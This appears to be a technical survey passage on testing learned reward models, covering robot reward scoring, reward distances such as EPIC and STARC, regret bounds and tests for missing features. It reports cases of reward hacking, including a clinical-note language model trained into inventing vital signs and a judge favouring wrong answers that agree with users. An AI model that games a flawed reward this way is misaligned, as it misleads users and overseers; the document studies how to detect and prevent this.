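Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, could serve as reward models for robots. Given a video and an instruction such as "put the mug by the window", they would score how well the robot did, without a feature list for every task. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) compared 22 such models on 2,831 episodes from real robots, with progress scores from 1 to 5 that people had verified. No model did well across all tasks. The team then trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 45,000 scored episodes. These took first and fourth place, ahead of much larger general models. A real robot succeeded more often when it learned from the 8-billion-parameter model's scores than from those of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, though human scores still worked better.

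Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues had to create many of their examples of failure. They either kept a successful video but changed the instruction, so that the robot appeared to have done the wrong thing, or cut the video off before the task was complete. They also added some real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people evaluate robots in many places. Changing the instruction can turn a video of an arm carrying coffee around a laptop into a failed attempt to fetch an apple, but neither method can produce a video of the arm carrying coffee over the laptop, because both reuse the motions in the original video.

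Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that this shortage of bad behaviour makes current reward models score behaviour too highly. They compared three models' rankings of RoboArena videos with people's. The rankings matched on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52 to 62 per cent for tool use, where guessing would give 50. In another test, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores because the lid was moving towards its goal.

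Missing information in the video doesn't seem to be the models' main problem. Video doesn't show force or touch, but Tian and colleagues point out that people judged these behaviours accurately without measurements of either. In their next experiment, they put examples of failure in the prompt of one model, which uses GPT-5 to score the frames. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for those videos raised it by about 10 per cent even on pouring and tool use. The model improved with no retraining and no new sensors, so it could already extract some of the information it needed. The examples came from the same kinds of task as the test, though, so the gain may be smaller for a task that nobody has recorded going wrong.

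Recording such failures is expensive, and some are dangerous. An alternative is to estimate the reward model's uncertainty, so that a robot can act cautiously where there is little data. But Tian and colleagues argue that it is extremely hard to estimate how often a model rewards bad behaviour from examples of good behaviour alone. They suggest starting with the failures that robots already produce in everyday testing, which laboratories usually throw away.

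## Testing whether the learned reward holds in new situations

A learned reward can predict a person's answers well and still send the mug over the laptop. Before relying on it, a designer can test it in this order:

1. Check its predictions on comparisons kept out of training, including some from new layouts.
2. Let the agent optimise it, and have people judge the behaviour.
3. If the behaviour is bad, compare its learned score with that of a good demonstration. If the bad behaviour scores higher, the reward is wrong. Otherwise the agent has failed to optimise it.
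4. Repeat the first two steps in scenes that vary things the features leave out.
5. Use the error on held-out comparisons to decide whether to collect more answers or change the features.

The third step adapts a check by Tien and colleagues. In their feeding task, an agent trained on the learned reward failed at the task but scored 277 under that reward, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 124. Under the true reward, the two agents scored −27 and 129 respectively, so the first agent had successfully optimised the wrong reward.

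### What each measure misses

| Measure | What the designer needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | More answers from people | Errors about behaviour that is rare in the data |
| Error across all states | The true reward, so usually a simulation | Small errors that add up over a route |
| True reward of the resulting behaviour | An optimised agent and someone to judge it | Errors that matter only in other scenes |
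| Regret | The best possible behaviour as well | Errors that matter only in other scenes |
| Distance between reward functions | A second reward and a sample of transitions | Errors about anything absent from the sample |

Accuracy is the easiest of these to measure and works well for some purposes. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several responses. When a reward model was used to train a language model, it also mattered whether the two came from the same family. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with similar accuracy on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same language model, quality improved steadily with one and collapsed with the other, although the learned reward rose in both cases. Benchmarks can mislead because, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains,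 their responses may differ greatly from those the language model writes during training.

If the true reward is known, a designer can measure the learned reward's numerical error in every state. But Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out in *STARC* (2023) that this error can be huge for two rewards that lead to the same behaviour, as when one is the other multiplied by 100. It can also be tiny for two that lead to opposite behaviour, if both are close to zero. Correlation avoids the problem of scale, but *LEMUR* (2026) notes that a learned reward can correlate well with the true one state by state and still rank whole behaviours wrongly.

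Judging a learned reward by the agent's behaviour tests what the designer cares about, but only in the situations tried. Suppose the person likes the arm to carry a mug to the left of a laptop best, to the right second, and over it least. A learned reward that swaps the last two still sends the mug left. But if a vase blocks the left, the arm carries the mug over the laptop, the route the person likes least. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, use an abstract version of this example to argue for comparing the rewards themselves.

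### Distances between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, ignores differences that never affect the best behaviour. One is scale. Another is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. EPIC removes the shaping from both rewards and then computes

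$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The regret from acting on the learned reward is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where $\|R\|_2$ is the size of the true reward. $K$ is the largest factor by which an agent that is optimal for either reward makes some transition more often than the sample contains it. If the sample leaves out a transition that one of these agents makes, there is no bound.

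Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze and then in a version with the wall moved. A reward learned from comparisons had an EPIC distance of 0.07 from the true reward. New agents trained on it scored −5.6 in the original maze and −5.0 in the altered one, about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Another method trained a reward and an agent together. Its agent did about as well, scoring −5.4, but its reward had a distance of 0.57 from the true one, and new agents trained on that reward scored −27.

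They also designed an incorrect reward whose error the test could miss. It matched the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.02 on random movements and almost zero on an expert's movements. A mixture of the two visited the spot more often, and the distance measured on it was 0.40.

Later distances address other weaknesses. EPIC may evaluate a learned reward on impossible transitions, such as a mug jumping across the table, where the reward's values mean little. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) therefore introduced DARD, which uses more realistic transitions. Skalse and colleagues proved that their STARC distances give both lower and upper bounds on worst-case regret, relative to the range between the best and worst behaviour. In small random environments, one STARC distance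 had a 0.86 correlation with regret, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. However, it requires estimates of long-run reward, which take a lot of computation in large environments. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) introduced a distance designed for small samples. In the paper's example, a 100-cell grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent moving one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

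All these distances compare one reward with another, and outside simulations the true reward is unknown. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, because rewards that agree are more likely to be right, but this helps little if they all lack the same feature.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient uses people's comparisons instead of a second reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines it as

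$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ count the pairs on which the learned reward agrees and disagrees with the person, $X_0$ counts ties only in the learned reward, and $Y_0$ counts ties only in the person's answers. With eight agreements, two disagreements and no ties, it is 0.6. It needs a fair amount of data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on rewards for a racing game, found that it predicted success reliably only above a certain number of comparisons, and that the 40 or fewer in the main experiments were probably too few.

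### Why a low error can come with high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model with low training error can lead to high regret when the agent's behaviour differs from the training data.

For a finite set of routes, the condition is easy to derive. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average size of the learned reward's error over the training routes, and let $m$ be the share of training routes taken up by the best route or by the route the agent chooses, whichever is rarer. The agent chooses wrongly only if the learned reward underrates the best route, overrates the chosen one, or both, so

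$$\text{regret} \;\le\; |\text{error on best route}| + |\text{error on chosen route}| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{m}.$$

If the data include every route, a small enough error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, regret can still be high if the learned reward favours a bad route that is rare enough in the data.

In the first mug example, routes A and B have true rewards of −4 and −2, but the learner without a laptop feature scored them −1 and −2. If 1 per cent of the training routes are like A and the rest are like B, its average error is 0.03. If it also ranks routes of the same kind correctly, it gets 98 per cent of random pairs right. It still chooses A over B, with a regret of 2. If only one route in 10,000 is like A, the error falls to 0.0003 and the accuracy rises to 99.98 per cent, but the regret is still 2.

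A penalty for departing from the original behaviour helps only if it is strong. Suppose the penalty is $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence, as before, and the original arm takes route A in 1 per cent of cases. After training on the learned reward, it takes A in 3 per cent of cases if $\eta = 1$, 60 per cent if $\eta = 5$ and 99.6 per cent if $\eta = 10$.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, proved a bound for agents with this kind of penalty. If the regret includes the penalty, it is at most

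$$\frac{\eta}{2} \times \text{coverage factor} \times \text{variance of the reward error on the labelled data}.$$

The coverage factor compares how often the trained agent produces a behaviour with how often the labelled data contain it. It is the largest such ratio over all behaviours when the agent is trained on the learned reward, the true reward or any mixture of the two. The bound assumes that the labelled data have some chance of including anything the original agent can do, and that training finds the exact optimum. In the mug example with $\eta = 5$, the coverage factor is 60 and the variance is 0.089, so the bound is about 13, while the actual regret is 1.6.

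The bound suggests collecting labels on outputs that a trained agent might produce. Dandapanthula and colleagues do this with a method they call envelope sampling. For each possible output, they calculate the highest probability that an agent could give it after training on any reward close to the current one. They then sample outputs for labelling in proportion to these probabilities.

One test used a language model that writes clinical notes and an automated judge that rewarded complete notes. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, though such notes were rare at first. Another language model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. Training then raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6 to 19.8 per cent when the eight notes were typical, but lowered it to 1.0 per cent when they came from envelope sampling. A stronger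 language model, rather than doctors, labelled the notes.

In another test, a judge favoured wrong answers that agreed with the user. Envelope sampling needed about 450 draws to find and label every relevant answer, compared with more than 14,000 for ordinary sampling.

### Correcting the reward model during training

Language-model training often starts with comparisons between responses from the original model. As training changes the model, its responses look less and less like the ones people compared. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, correct for this without collecting new answers. They pause training, give each old comparison the weight

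$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(b)},$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the model writes response $a$, and refit the reward model. Training then continues with a penalty for departing from the current model instead of the original one. The weights work as they do for actively selected questions, by moving the best-fitting reward towards one that suits the responses the model now writes.

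The table shows the percentage of cases in which a larger reward model, used in place of people, rated the trained model's response above a reference response.

| Task and model | Standard training | Reward refitted once | Refitted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
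| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the weights. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 because the exact values vary so much. As a result, a pair that has become a million times more likely counts at most 1.4 per cent more. In a separate run on summaries, changing only the reference point of the penalty raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7 per cent.

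Reweighting also cannot add a missing feature. If the arm whose reward lacks a laptop feature starts to take route A often, exact weights make comparisons between A and B count more. The arm may then go around the laptop, but only because the reward that best fits those comparisons favours tilting the mug.

### A test for missing features

A test can reveal a missing feature only if that feature varies in the test scenes. The designer needs a list of things that might matter but are not in the feature set, such as electronics, people nearby, how full the mug is and what the table is made of. Entries can come from users, incident reports and a language model. The scenes should vary each of these things independently, to break correlations that held in training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the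 coin always lies to the right, so an agent may learn to run right instead of to get the coin. Moving the coin shows which it has learned. In the mug task, the laptop should be on each side of the table in different scenes, and low routes should sometimes pass over the laptop.

Designers can model such a test on one by Amin and colleagues, who randomised the start, goal, objects and layout, and compared 250 pairs of routes per scene. For two of their four tasks, they also added misleading objects. After a robot had learned to pack a paintbrush, for example, they introduced a toothbrush, which has a similar name, and a broomstick, which has a similar shape. Their test relied on a known simulated preference, so a designer without one has to ask people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes human evaluation as the gold standard, but expensive and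 hard to scale.

People should watch the optimised behaviour from an angle that shows the whole scene, without being told which feature is under test. They should then compare routes that the learned reward scores as equal but that differ in something on the list. If a person is indifferent between two routes, two independent answers to the same question agree half the time. If the person picks one route 88 per cent of the time, the answers agree 79 per cent of the time. With 20 pairs of routes, 15 or more agreements would occur only about 2 per cent of the time if the person were indifferent. Consistent preferences between "equal" routes show that the reward is wrong, and the earlier checks on choice sets and moved objects can help establish why.

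The number of scenes needed depends on how often the failure occurs. If it occurs in a share $f$ of random scenes, it appears at least once in $n$ scenes with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. For a failure in 1 per cent of scenes, reaching 95 per cent takes

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

or 299 scenes. If observers notice only 80 per cent of failures, it takes 373. If the test never varies the feature responsible, the failure may never appear, however many scenes the designer tries.

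Staging scenes reveals failures in fewer tests. Suppose one home scene in ten contains a laptop, and the arm fails in a tenth of those. Putting a laptop in every test scene raises the rate of these failures from 1 to 10 per cent, so 29 scenes give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If the arm always fails when a laptop and an open cup are both present, and each is placed independently in half the scenes, the failure has a 95 per cent chance of appearing within 11 scenes. To estimate how often staged failures would happen in normal use, the designer must multiply their rate in the staged scenes by the proportion of normal scenes that contain the same objects.

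### When to stop collecting answers

To see whether more answers would help, the designer can train on a quarter, a half and all of the data and compare the errors on the same held-out comparisons. If the error is still falling, collecting more answers is worthwhile. If it has levelled off well above the noise level in human answers, the designer should change the features or the questions. If it has fallen to the noise level, more answers of the same kind will not improve these predictions.

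Asking the same questions twice gives an estimate of the noise. If a person gives their less likely answer to a question with probability $e$, two independent answers differ with probability

$$d = 2e(1-e).$$

Even a perfect reward model gets a share $e$ of such answers wrong. If the share of repeated answers that differ, $d$, is 18 per cent and every question is equally hard, $e$ is 10 per cent. But if some questions are answered at random and the rest always the same way, the average $e$ is 18 per cent. In general, the average $e$ lies between $\tfrac12(1-\sqrt{1-2d})$ and $d$, and asking each question more than twice narrows the range.

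In the earlier example, where lowness is known, clearance is missing and the two are unrelated, about 24 per cent of repeated answers would differ. The noise is therefore between 14 and 24 per cent, and its true value is 16 per cent. The learner's error levels off above that range, at 39 per cent, which is the error floor caused by the missing feature. Changing the features is therefore the right choice, and it is the one the rule gives.

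The rule can suggest a missing feature where there is none, or overlook a real one. People who remember their first answer will repeat it, which makes the noise look too low and falsely suggests a missing feature. The error can also level off because the network is too small or its training has stalled. If different people answer the repeated questions, stable differences in taste look like noise, so at least some repeats should go to the same person. The held-out questions should be a random sample, because actively selected ones may be unusually hard.

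The worst case is a missing feature whose effect can't be seen in the test data. If the lower route is always farther from the laptop too, a learner that considers only height predicts 95 per cent of answers correctly, the most that the noise in the answers allows. Its error equals the noise, so the stopping rule is met. The mistake shows only in scenes where a low route passes over the laptop.
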